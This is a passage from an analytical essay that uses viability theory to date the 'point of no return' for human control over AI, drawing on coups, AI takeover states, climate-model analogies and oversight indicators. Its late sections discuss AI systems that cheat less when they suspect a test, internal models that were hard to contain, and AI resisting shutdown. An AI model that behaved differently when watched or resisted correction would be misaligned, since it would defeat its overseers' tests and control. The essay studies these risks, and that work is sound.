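Even the narrower claim is only about formal authority. If the ministry signs every irreversible decision that an AI system recommends, the ministry has all the control mass. Shu and Wei warn elsewhere in the paper that people who merely ratify a machine's decisions under time pressure haven't kept sovereignty, but the theorem's conditions don't exclude such cases. A modeller could repair the measure by crediting each decision to whoever determined it. If the ministry decides for itself in 5 per cent of cases and otherwise follows the AI, its control mass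 falls from a million to 50,000, and the AI gets the other 950,000.

Gradual disempowerment can also get past the first boundary, since a series of reversible decisions can add up to an irreversible change. An office that hands one more task to AI can take it back next month, but after ten years of such decisions, nobody may be left who knows how to do the work.

The three boundaries are more useful as a definition of a safe set. The theorem assumes that they hold at all times, whereas a viability model would test whether people can keep them in place despite the pressure to save money. Shu and Wei describe that pressure well enough to model it, but the model would still need the controls that people have against it, such as audits and legal limits, and an estimate of their strength.

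### Which institutions count

Defining the safe set by institutional control requires specifying which institutions count. "Humanity" is not specific enough because, as Chin and colleagues point out, it has no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless organisations. The table compares three possible standards. Here, an institution is accountable if the people it affects have an established way to overrule it or replace its leaders.

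| Who makes the decisions | Any human institution | Accountable institutions | Elected governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parliament that often amends AI proposals | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A parliament that passes whatever an AI proposes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A company that runs hospitals under laws it can't ignore | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| A dictator and loyal officials | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

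The choice of standard determines how much Davidson's main objection matters. If he is right that power would end up with a few owners and officials, that world would still be safe under the first standard. It would be unsafe under the second, so under that standard his argument would only change how the failure is described.

Under the strictest standard, a model of the whole world would start outside the safe set, because many countries have no elected government. The world would then also start outside the kernel, so the model couldn't be used to find when the world leaves it. The modeller can instead apply the standard to one country at a time, or make elected government everywhere a target and check whether the world is still in that target's capture basin.

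Measuring control against today's level avoids that problem, but control still has to be defined carefully. A commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* observed that even now, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off, because the law protects its owner. If control meant that the majority gets its way, people would have lost it long before AI. The accountability standard avoids this result, since courts that protect a company from a majority can be part of an accountable system.

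Davidson thinks that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He compares leaving decisions to humans when such an AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Requiring control by human institutions rules out that handover, however well the AI would govern. It also allows human governments to govern badly, because it restricts who decides but not what they decide.

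Whether bad human rule belongs in the safe set is harder to settle. Kulveit and colleagues set aside the question of whether today's institutions are just. A modeller has some reason to do the same, since people disagree about justice and have often replaced bad governments. But they could do so partly because those governments needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A dictator who used AI to stage a coup might need none of them. If the model has a state variable for how much the government relies on people, that regime and an ordinary dictatorship are different states, even if they have the same cruel laws. A modeller could then count the ordinary dictatorship as safe, because its people can still bring it down, and the other as unsafe.

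## How the three safe sets move the point of no return

Neither correctability nor institutional control implies the other, even if an AI takeover would end both. A country can keep the ability to correct its AI systems and still lose control of its government, for instance in a coup, and the reverse can also happen. A six-state model, small enough to prune by hand, shows how this affects the point of no return.

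### Six states

| State | People can correct AI systems | Institutions in charge | No AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: today's world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: heavy delegation, but people can still correct the systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: institutions in charge, but correction no longer possible | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: authorised handover of power to AI | No | No | Yes |
| E: human coup with AI that the new rulers can correct | Yes | No | Yes |
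| F: AI takeover | No | No | No |

In state C, parliaments and ministries still decide on taxes, laws and wars, but they can no longer change or replace the AI systems that carry out those decisions.

The moves between states are invented. People can keep the world in A for as long as they like or let it go on to B. B doesn't last, and from there people have to choose C, D or E. From C the world goes on to D or F, and people don't choose which. Systems that nobody can correct gain power either because institutions sign it over or because the systems take it. D, E and F are permanent.

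The pruning rule removes every state from which people can't be sure of reaching a state that is still on the list. If safety means no takeover, the list starts as A, B, C, D and E. The first pass removes C, because the world might go from there to F. B stays, because people can choose D or E from there, and the second pass removes nothing.

If safety means correctability, the safe states are A, B and E, and all three survive. If it means institutional control, the safe states are A, B and C. The first pass removes C because it can lead only to D or F, which are both unacceptable. The second pass removes B because C was its only acceptable next state, leaving only A. If safety requires both correctability and institutional control, the safe states are A and B, and the first pass removes B.

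Suppose the world is in A in year 0, B in year 1, C in year 2 and F in year 3.

| Safe set | Kernel | Last year in which people can still stay safe | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | A, B, D, E | 1 | 3 |
| Correctability | A, B, E | 1 | 2 |
| Institutional control | A | 0 | 3 |
| Correctability and institutional control | A | 0 | 2 |

People have to act before the world enters C to avoid a takeover or to stay able to correct the systems, but before it enters B to keep their institutions in charge. Institutional control is a harder standard to meet than correctability, because people lose their last chance to preserve it three years before anything visibly fails. The breach dates alone would suggest the opposite, since institutions stay in charge until year 3, a year longer than people can correct the systems.

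The size of a safe set doesn't predict the size of its kernel either. The safe sets for correctability and institutional control each contain three states, but one kernel contains all three and the other contains only one.

Some of these results depend on treating the move out of C as an opponent's choice. If the world instead goes from C to D nine times in ten, and the modeller accepts a 10 per cent risk of takeover, C belongs in the kernel for no takeover and people can wait until year 2. These odds don't affect the result for institutional control, which fails in D as well as in F. That result depends instead on the assumption that people can hold the world in A. If competition can push the world into B whatever people do, the kernel for institutional control is empty, while the kernels for no takeover and for correctability stay the same.

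### Coups and handovers

B is in the kernel for correctability only because a coup is still possible there. No other move from B keeps AI systems correctable, so a planner who took the kernel literally would have to recommend a coup. If a country made coups impossible, a reform almost everybody would welcome, B would drop out of the kernel and the point of no return for correctability would move from year 1 back to year 0.

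The remedy is to specify who must be able to make corrections. If it is an elected legislature, E is unsafe from the start, so the safe set is A and B, and the kernel is A alone.

When safety means no takeover, people in B can stay safe through either the handover or the coup. But perhaps the handover should count as a takeover if AI systems manipulated the legislature, and the coup should if the systems outlast the dictator. The next table shows the effect of reclassifying each.

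| What counts as an AI takeover | Kernel | Last year in which people can still stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| F only | A, B, D, E | 1 |
| F and D | A, B, E | 1 |
| F and E | A, B, D | 1 |
| F, D and E | A | 0 |

Reclassifying only the coup state or only the handover state leaves the point of no return where it was, because people can still escape to the other state. Reclassifying both moves it forward a year, and the safe set then has the same members as institutional control. A modeller who tried one change at a time would wrongly conclude that these classifications don't affect the point of no return.

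### Standards that people can meet separately but not together

If we change one rule so that C can last indefinitely, institutions can stay in charge forever without being able to correct the AI systems. The kernel for institutional control then grows to A, B and C, while the kernel for correctability is still A, B and E.

But a country in B can't have both. It can keep its institutions in charge by moving to C, or keep the systems correctable by moving to E, and no move does both. The kernel for the combined standard is still A alone. In general, for two safe sets $K_1$ and $K_2$,

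$$\mathrm{Viab}_U(K_1 \cap K_2) \subseteq \mathrm{Viab}_U(K_1) \cap \mathrm{Viab}_U(K_2),$$

and the left side can be much smaller, because the policy that preserves one property may destroy the other. If one team studied correctability and another studied institutional control, each could truthfully report in year 1 that there was still time. Anyone who wanted both would already have run out of it.

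### Shelters, lakes and backwaters

Climate researchers ran into the same difficulty earlier because they want to limit environmental damage without leaving people poor. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) classified the possible states in problems of this kind in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*. Their classification adds to viability theory a distinction between what happens by default, without special effort, and what people can bring about by managing the system. They picture humanity in a boat that can drift with the current or row against it, except in the rapids.

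The classification divides the viability kernel into four regions:

- **Shelter.** The world stays acceptable for ever by default.
- **Glade.** The world needs management for a while, but people can reach a shelter without passing through unacceptable states.
- **Lake.** People can keep the world acceptable for ever by managing it. They can also reach a shelter, but only by way of unacceptable states.
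- **Backwater.** People can keep the world acceptable for ever by managing it, but they can never reach a shelter.

If $u_0$ is the default and $K$ is the safe set, the shelter is $S = \mathrm{Viab}_{\{u_0\}}(K)$, and a backwater is any state in $\mathrm{Viab}_U(K)$ outside $\mathrm{Capt}_U(S)$. Heitzig and colleagues give a "machine world" as an example of a backwater. People there control nature in every detail and live well, but they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly and can never stop managing it. The worst region outside the kernel is the trench, from which there is no way back.

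Applying this to the six states requires an assumption about what happens by default. Suppose that A drifts to B and B drifts to C unless people make an effort to prevent it, and that C is again temporary.

| State | No takeover | Correctability | Institutional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Glade | Glade | Backwater |
| B | Glade | Glade | Outside the kernel |
| C | Outside the kernel | Trench | Outside the kernel |
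| D | Shelter | Trench | Trench |
| E | Shelter | Shelter | Trench |
| F | Trench | Trench | Trench |

A shelter can be a bad outcome. Under correctability, the only shelter is a dictatorship, because after a coup with correctable AI, the AI stays correctable without further effort. Under institutional control there is no shelter, so today's world can last only as long as every generation keeps refusing to delegate more.

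The classification also gives a more detailed answer to when it is too late. Heitzig and colleagues propose five nested boundaries for the planet where earlier work had one. The outermost, the "ultimate" boundary, is the edge of the acceptable region, and crossing it is the breach. The "foresighted" boundary is the edge of the kernel, which is the point of no return as defined here. The "no-regrets" boundary lies inside it, and beyond this boundary people can never reach a shelter. The "provident" boundary surrounds the shelters and glades, and the "safe" boundary surrounds the shelters alone. A world that slips from a lake into a backwater crosses the no-regrets boundary. It can still stay acceptable for ever, but people can no longer reach a state where they could stop working to keep it that way.

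Redrawing the safe set can move a state from one region to another even when nothing in the world has changed. In one of Heitzig and colleagues' examples, two kinds of plant compete for a patch of land. Under normal harvesting, the less productive kind settles at 52 per cent cover and the more productive kind at 79 per cent. Limiting the harvest raises the less productive kind to 79 per cent as well. Each kind changes the soil in its own favour, so switching from one to the other involves a period when both are sparse.

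If the lowest acceptable cover is 65 per cent, a farmer with the less productive plant is in a lake, and can either limit the harvest for ever or accept some bad years to switch plants. Lowering the threshold to 45 per cent puts the same land in a shelter, because cover of 52 per cent is then acceptable and needs no limit on harvesting.

### A climate model with two limits

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017), the final version of their paper on climate and the economy, applies the classification to its three-variable model. In the model, $c$ is the carbon in the atmosphere above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes (GtC), $y$ is yearly output in dollars, and $k$ is knowledge of renewable energy, measured by the renewable energy produced so far.

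$$\frac{dc}{dt} = e - \frac{c}{50}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (\beta - \theta c)\,y, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = r - \frac{k}{50}$$

Emissions $e$ add carbon, and oceans, plants and soil remove it over about fifty years. Output grows at a basic rate $\beta$ of 3 per cent a year, minus climate damage in proportion to the carbon. Knowledge grows with renewable production $r$ and fades over about fifty years, roughly a working life. The economy's demand for energy is proportional to its output, and renewables supply the share

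$$\frac{(k/\sigma)^2}{1 + (k/\sigma)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the level of knowledge at which they cost the same as fossil fuels.

One control halves the basic growth rate to 1.5 per cent. The other uses taxes and subsidies to halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, which lowers $\sigma$ by about 30 per cent. The carbon limit is 345 GtC, and the floor for output is $4 \times 10^{13}$ dollars a year, its level in 2000.

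By default the world ends up in one of two states. If knowledge of renewables grows fast enough, fossil fuels disappear, the extra carbon drains away and output grows without limit. Otherwise renewables die out, and climate damage rises until it cancels growth at $\theta c = \beta$. The basic growth rate $\beta$ therefore determines how much carbon the fossil economy ends up with, and the carbon determines its output.

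| Basic growth rate | Final carbon (GtC) | Final output (dollars a year) | Within the carbon limit | Above the welfare floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (default) | 350 | 4.84 × 10¹³ | No | Yes |
| 2.7% | 315 | 4.4 × 10¹³ | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5% (low growth) | 175 | 2.42 × 10¹³ | Yes | No |

If the carbon limit were the only constraint, permanent low growth would be safe. The welfare floor rules it out, because under low growth the world would produce little more than half of what it produced in 2000. The default would satisfy the welfare floor but not the carbon limit, so neither of these simple policies is safe when both limits apply.

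According to the paper's equations, basic growth satisfies both limits when it is between roughly 2.5 and 2.95 per cent, and people can average 2.7 per cent by switching back and forth between default and low growth. (One passage in the paper states that no growth rate satisfies both limits, but the formulas and results section contradict this.) The result is a backwater, in which the economy runs on fossil fuels for ever and stays acceptable only as long as people keep restraining it. If they could never get basic growth below 2.95 per cent, the backwater would disappear, and the best they could do in that part of the state space would be to move in and out of the acceptable region repeatedly.

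None of the three safe sets for AI has a welfare floor. A world that gave up computers altogether would satisfy all three, because it would have no takeover, no uncorrectable AI systems and no institutions under AI control. A modeller who regards giving up most of AI's benefits as a failure has to add a floor, and this can change the result as much as it does in the climate model. In the six-state example, the kernel for institutional control would be empty if staying in A for ever fell below the floor.

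### Lasting safety or uninterrupted acceptability

Kittel and colleagues estimate that around 2015 the world had 240 GtC of extra carbon and an economic output of $7 \times 10^{13}$ dollars, both well inside the limits. But knowledge of renewables was only about an eighth of the break-even level, which in the model gives renewables 1.5 per cent of the energy supply. Halving the relative cost of renewables would at first raise that share to about 3 per cent.

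The paper's calculation places this state in a lake, where people must choose between eventual safety and uninterrupted acceptability. They can push the energy transition and eventually reach the shelter, where they no longer need any climate policy, but the world breaks at least one of the limits on the way. Or they can restrain growth and never break a limit, but then they depend on that restraint forever. Heitzig and colleagues call this choice the lake dilemma. The lake is also time-limited, so people can't put off the choice indefinitely.

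The viability kernel only tests whether people can keep conditions acceptable without interruption, so it can't determine whether restraint or the transition is the better choice. Restraint passes this test and the transition fails it, even though the transition leads to the safer world.

Humanity may not really face this dilemma. In the final version of their paper, Kittel and colleagues warn that whether the present is classified as a lake depends on how fine the grid is. They also cite *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), in which a learning program searched for good policies in the same model by trial and error. The program's results suggest that the present is in a glade, so people could reach the shelter without breaking either limit if they time the mix of carbon taxes and subsidies correctly. The grid method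 tends to underestimate capture basins, and a glade is part of one, so the method could easily have misclassified a glade as a lake.

Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges (2018), in *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System*, reduce the dilemma to its simplest form. Each generation can either accept suffering to guarantee high wellbeing for everyone after it, or leave the next generation with the same choice, under a continuing risk of permanent collapse. If that risk never falls, waiting can't be relied on to keep conditions acceptable indefinitely, and the case for accepting a temporary period of suffering becomes much stronger.

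A similar dilemma could arise with AI, depending on the safe set. Suppose people can keep their AI systems correctable forever by watching them constantly. They could also hand alignment research to systems that nobody can correct for five years, and this would reliably produce systems that accept correction without being watched, with no takeover along the way. Those five years are unacceptable if safety means correctability, so the world is in a lake. If safety means no takeover, the plan is acceptable throughout and the world is in a glade, where there is no dilemma. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the plan and still disagree about whether it involves a sacrifice. In practice, they would mostly argue about how reliably the plan would work.

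### The cost of getting back

So far, a state has been either inside the kernel or outside it. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) instead assigns each state a cost of restoration. The cost is zero inside the kernel, because people can avoid failure altogether. Outside it, the cost is finite if people can restore what they have lost before some deadline, and infinite if they can't.

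Martin's example is a real lake, which phosphorus from farms can turn from clear to murky. With $P$ for the phosphorus in the water and $L$ for the amount that farms add each year,

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -bP + L + \frac{P^8}{1+P^8}.$$

The lake loses phosphorus at rate $b$. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake bed releases back into the water, which is negligible when the water is clean and large once $P$ gets near 1. A manager can change the farms' input by at most 0.1 per unit of time, so the input is a state variable, like speed in the dependence-and-braking example. The lake has to stay clear, with $P$ at most 0.5, and the farmers need an input of at least 0.1 to make a profit.

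How long a breach lasts depends on how quickly the lake loses phosphorus. If it loses phosphorus fairly quickly ($b = 0.8$), the manager can always get clear water back by cutting the input to the farmers' minimum and waiting. If it loses phosphorus slowly ($b = 0.4$), the water can settle in a murky state that persists even if farming stops. Both lakes have states inside the safe set from which a breach is unavoidable. A kernel excludes all these states without distinguishing between them, but Martin's measure separates those that lead to a breach of a few years from those that lead to a permanent one.

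The answer also depends on whether the farmers' losses are forbidden or merely expensive. Martin first gives any loss an infinite cost, so that the manager may never cut the input below 0.1. In a second version, the cost adds up the time the water is murky and the farmers' losses, each with its own weight:

$$\text{cost} = c_1 \times (\text{time with murky water}) + c_2 \times (\text{farmers' total losses}).$$

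The best policy is then to cut the input below the farmers' minimum until the lake clears, which it does faster this way, and then raise it again. This sometimes saves a lake that would be lost under the stricter rule. In the slow lake, for example, with $P = 0.9$ and the input already at 0.1, phosphorus keeps rising and the lake never clears if the input stays there. If the manager instead cuts the input to zero at the permitted speed, phosphorus rises slightly and then falls to a safe level, after which farming can resume.

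A comparable AI case would be a government that needs emergency powers for six months to disconnect AI systems it can no longer correct. If the safe set forbids any lapse in institutional control, the model excludes this policy. If the model instead allows a lapse but penalizes it, the policy may be the way back to the safe set with the lowest penalty.

The weights are then open to dispute. Martin tried two pairs, and the best temporary cut was deeper under the pair that put more emphasis on clear water. Somebody modelling AI would have to decide how many months without accountable government are as bad as a year without correctability. That is no easier than choosing a safe set, but it lets people disagree by degrees. Martin's measure also leaves out what the manager spends on the policy, so a value of zero doesn't mean that staying safe requires little spending.

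The same calculation works for the country whose brakes weaken as its dependence on AI grows, if it can reverse that dependence after an overshoot. The table shows how many years the country spends above each limit, depending on when it starts to brake.

| Braking begins in year | Limit 50 | Limit 70 | Limit 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 27 | 22 | 12 |
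| 4 | For ever | For ever | For ever |

The yes-or-no deadlines for these limits were years 1.3, 2.6 and 3.4. Under the strict limit, missing the deadline by a few months leads to a fairly short failure, which gets longer with further delay over the next two years. Under the loose limit, the failure goes from zero to twelve years, and then becomes permanent, within about two months of delay. Both deadlines are points of no return by the same definition, but only the strict one works as an early warning.

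Measuring how long a breach lasts can also bring the three definitions of safety closer together. Suppose that, in the original six-state model, people can overthrow the dictatorship in E after ten years and return to A. The kernel for institutional control is still A alone, because ten years of dictatorship is a breach. But the breach that follows from B now lasts ten years instead of forever. A modeller who tolerates a breach of that length would put the last chance to act before C, as the other two definitions do.

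Such figures assume that the model still holds during the bad period. In *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015) show how this assumption can fail in a model of the carbon cycle. Its equations allow the land to recover from having almost no plants or soil carbon, but human civilisation would have collapsed in the meantime, and the model would no longer describe the world. The researchers therefore count only the starting states from which the land never gets close to that condition. As people take more carbon from the land, the share of starting states that pass this test falls. For much of this increase, the share that eventually recovers doesn't change, so a modeller who looked only at recovery would miss the decline.

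The ten-year dictatorship has the same weakness. If the rulers no longer need soldiers or taxpayers, the loss from the coup may be infinite after all. People who want to keep their institutions in charge would then again have to act before B.

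## Measuring the variables and testing the result

Every worked example so far began from an invented state. A modeller of the real AI transition has to find out the world's current state and be able to tell when it has reached a threshold. Most of the variables that matter are hard to measure, and in late 2026 some were becoming harder to measure.

### From a variable to something countable

Modellers cannot measure a country's dependence on AI directly, so they need an indicator they can count and an explicit assumption about how it relates to that dependence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators for one industry, the AI companies' own research. Much of the paper concerns the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight that research needs and how much it gets.

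Automation can widen the gap because AI systems that do research produce more code and experiments to check, while a company that employs fewer people has fewer reviewers. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from actual oversight, since a company may have reviewers and tools but decide that using them costs too much. For a modeller, capacity is mainly relevant to correctability, and actual oversight to institutional control.

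The first four indicators in the table come from their paper. The fifth is an obvious addition for dependence.

| Variable | Indicator | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | Number of human researchers | Companies may keep people whose work AI has taken over |
| Need for oversight | High-stakes decisions in which staff use AI | Staff stop noticing routine use |
| Oversight achieved | Mistakes that got past reviewers and came to light later | Mistakes that nobody ever finds don't count |
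| AI systems' access | Lists of what the systems have permission to do | Systems may be able to get more access by themselves |
| Dependence | How well an organisation works during a drill without AI | The most dependent organisations refuse to take part |

All five errors make the world look safer than it is. Outsiders can estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources, but only the companies can count permissions or missed mistakes, so an independent modeller knows least about oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some sensitive figures to governments in confidence. They also recommend reading the indicators together. More use of AI in important decisions might only mean that the systems have improved, but it is worrying if defects in their work are rising too.

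A threshold also needs an observable meaning. If it is set at "half of all critical work", the model should explain what a country at 49 per cent can do that a country at 51 per cent can't. For correctability, the threshold might be the point beyond which hospitals, banks and power companies could no longer run for three months without AI, with losses the public would tolerate. Scores chosen for convenience, such as the exam results that place Park and colleagues' threshold in 2023, are a poor substitute.

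Dependence on AI can make that dependence harder to measure. METR has run a trial that compares how fast software developers work with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The refusals are themselves data on dependence, although a developer who won't work without AI may still be able to.

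Even a precise count may need a long chain of assumptions to become a state variable. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis that some of his colleagues at METR dispute, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. A simple version of such a calculation treats research as a mixture of code and everything else:

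$$\text{research} \propto \text{code}^{\,a} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-a}$$

If $a = 0.4$ and other work stays the same, eight times as much code means $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$ times as much research. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold, which means $4^{0.4} \approx 1.7$ times as much research.

Asking the researchers directly avoids the formula, but their answers can be unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and had framing problems, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

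### An uncertain pace

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is the best public measurement of the speed of AI progress inside a leading company. It covers well-specified tasks and compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's main capability index gives 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

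Readers can't narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but outsiders can't check, so it is safer to keep the whole range and give its upper half more weight.

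The choice of capability measure also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures but not in the fourth. A modeller who used only the fourth would have started by assuming slower progress.

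The dependence model shows how much an error in the pace can cost. The country starts at 20 and adds 10 points a year, with constant brakes of 5. Suppose that dependence speeds up in proportion to AI progress, which is a strong assumption because people take time to adopt new systems. The stopping distance $v^2/2b$ grows with the square of the speed:

- At 1.3 times the old pace, the stopping distance is 17 points. Under the strict limit of 50, the government has until year 1.0 instead of year 2.
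- At twice the old pace, it is 40 points. Only 30 points separate the country from the limit, so it is already too late.
- At three times the old pace, it is 90 points, which is too far even for the loose limit of 90.

At one end of METR's range, there is therefore a year left before the deadline, and at the other end the deadline has already passed under every limit. In this example, the pace affects the result more than the choice of safe set, which people would probably argue about first.

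A wide range also makes thresholds hard to apply. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes how two versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 but called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Uncertainty this large makes 1.97 indistinguishable from 2.03. A modeller should therefore report the probability that the world has crossed the threshold rather than a yes or no, which would depend on noise.

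### Models that outsiders can't see

In late November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. An estimate of capability based on public models is therefore already out of date when it appears. By Mowshowitz's rough account, public models alone are compatible with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but adding the latest internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to run their AIs as outside users do.

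The correction for the gap between internal and public models depends on the variable. If internal models are six months ahead, and progress is twice as fast as before, then public models understate capability by a year of progress at the old pace. This matters for a safe set that excludes only takeovers, because a takeover could begin inside a laboratory. But hospitals and ministries can't come to depend on a system they have no access to, so public models are a reasonable guide to the wider economy's dependence today, though a poor guide to its dependence after the next release.

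A single variable for "AI capability" fails the sufficiency test if two worlds have the same public models but one has a much stronger model in a laboratory. The formal model needs separate variables for capability in use and capability in the laboratory, even if the modeller can give only a range for the second.

### Systems that suspect a test

The hardest variable to measure is the disposition of AI systems, meaning what they would do if they had the chance. Researchers study it by putting a system in a tempting situation and observing what it does. This method works only if the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

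The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the results are wrong, because a system can suspect a test and still behave normally. However, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a November experiment that found a large effect on a related model's behaviour. Given a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very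 tentative.

Let $a$ be the share of tests in which a system suspects a test, $r$ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and $q$ its rate when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{rate in tests} = a\,r + (1-a)\,q.$$

With the figures from this experiment and an awareness of 96 per cent, the tests would show misbehaviour in about 8 per cent of cases. If the same system suspected a test only 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use, its real rate would be about 31 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from two different models. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line, in which case 34 per cent is too low. As $a$ approaches 1, the term with $q$ disappears, and the tests give no information about the rate that matters.

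The loss is clearest when a system passes every test. A hundred tests without a failure would normally show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. If the system suspected it was being tested in all but four of them, and only those four count, the upper bound rises to 53 per cent.

Researchers could estimate $q$ by varying how obvious a test is and measuring how behaviour changes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2 lacks this measurement. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent or less for other recent models. But the company said little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how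 much.

### Widening the margin

If nobody can measure a variable, it is better to keep it in the model and give it a range of values than to leave it out. A model without a variable for disposition, for example, treats all AI systems as equally willing to accept correction. That assumption is usually favourable, and it makes the model place the point of no return too late. Using a range takes more computing time but keeps the uncertainty visible in the results.

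Let $y$ be everything that people can observe, and let $Z(y)$ be the set of states compatible with it. The cautious kernel contains the observations from which people can be sure of staying safe whichever of those states they are in:

$$\mathrm{Viab}^{\text{obs}}_U(K) = \{y : \text{some policy keeps } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \text{ for every } x(0) \in Z(y)\}$$

A policy may respond to later observations, but it can't depend on what people don't know. Requiring one such policy to work for every state in $Z(y)$ is stricter than checking that each state is in the ordinary kernel. Suppose a government doesn't know whether its AI systems would resist being switched off. If they would accept it, a gradual withdrawal works and a sudden one does intolerable damage. If they would resist, only a sudden withdrawal works, because a gradual one gives them time to prepare. Both states are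 in the ordinary kernel, since each has a policy that works. But unless the government can learn more before it has to choose, no single policy works in both, and it can no longer guarantee staying in the safe set.

In simpler cases, the unknown only moves the deadline. With constant brakes and a limit of 50, the government has to start braking when dependence reaches 40, in year 2. If its measurements may be 5 points too low, it has to start when the reading reaches 35, in year 1.5.

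The margin may also have to grow over time, because measurement may get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the British institute's findings, tracked the properties that allow people to catch AI systems doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If the possible error in the dependence example starts at 5 points and grows by 2 points a year, the deadline moves from year 1.5 to year 1.25. When the error is growing, waiting for better evidence before acting is a mistake unless somebody is working on better instruments.

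A margin can become so wide that no state is safe. That result is still useful if the modeller reports which unknown is responsible. In the example about pace, learning that progress was 1.3 times as fast as before, rather than three times, would replace "possibly too late already" with a year in which to act. The difference between the two dates measures how valuable it would be to learn the true pace.

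### Four checks

Once the model has a starting state, the modeller can test how much its answer depends on the choices behind it. It makes sense to start with the safe set, because it determines which variables are needed. The variables come before the controls because they determine what the controls can act on. The tolerated probability comes last because it has no meaning until the safe set, variables and controls are settled.

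The modeller should vary the safe set by calculating the date separately for correctability, for no takeover and for institutional control, then moving the thresholds within each. If people want more than one of these, the modeller should also calculate a date for the combination. When all the dates fall close together, people who disagree about what safety means can still agree about when to act.

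**Adding and removing variables.** Freezing each variable at its present value shows how much it contributes. The modeller should also add the strongest candidate from the sufficiency test, even if its equation is a guess. A variable that seems unimportant under one safe set can be decisive under another. Compared with holding the brakes constant, letting them weaken brought the deadline forward by 0.7 years under the strict limit and 2.6 years under the loose one. The modeller can drop any variable that makes no difference under any of the safe sets and use the saved computation for a finer grid.

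Each control needs a named actor who would have to use it and, preferably, a precedent in which a similar actor used a similar control. The modeller can then vary the control by weakening, strengthening, delaying and removing it. Controls that don't exist yet, such as a verified international agreement to slow AI development, belong in separate rows so that readers can see how much of the remaining time depends on inventing them.

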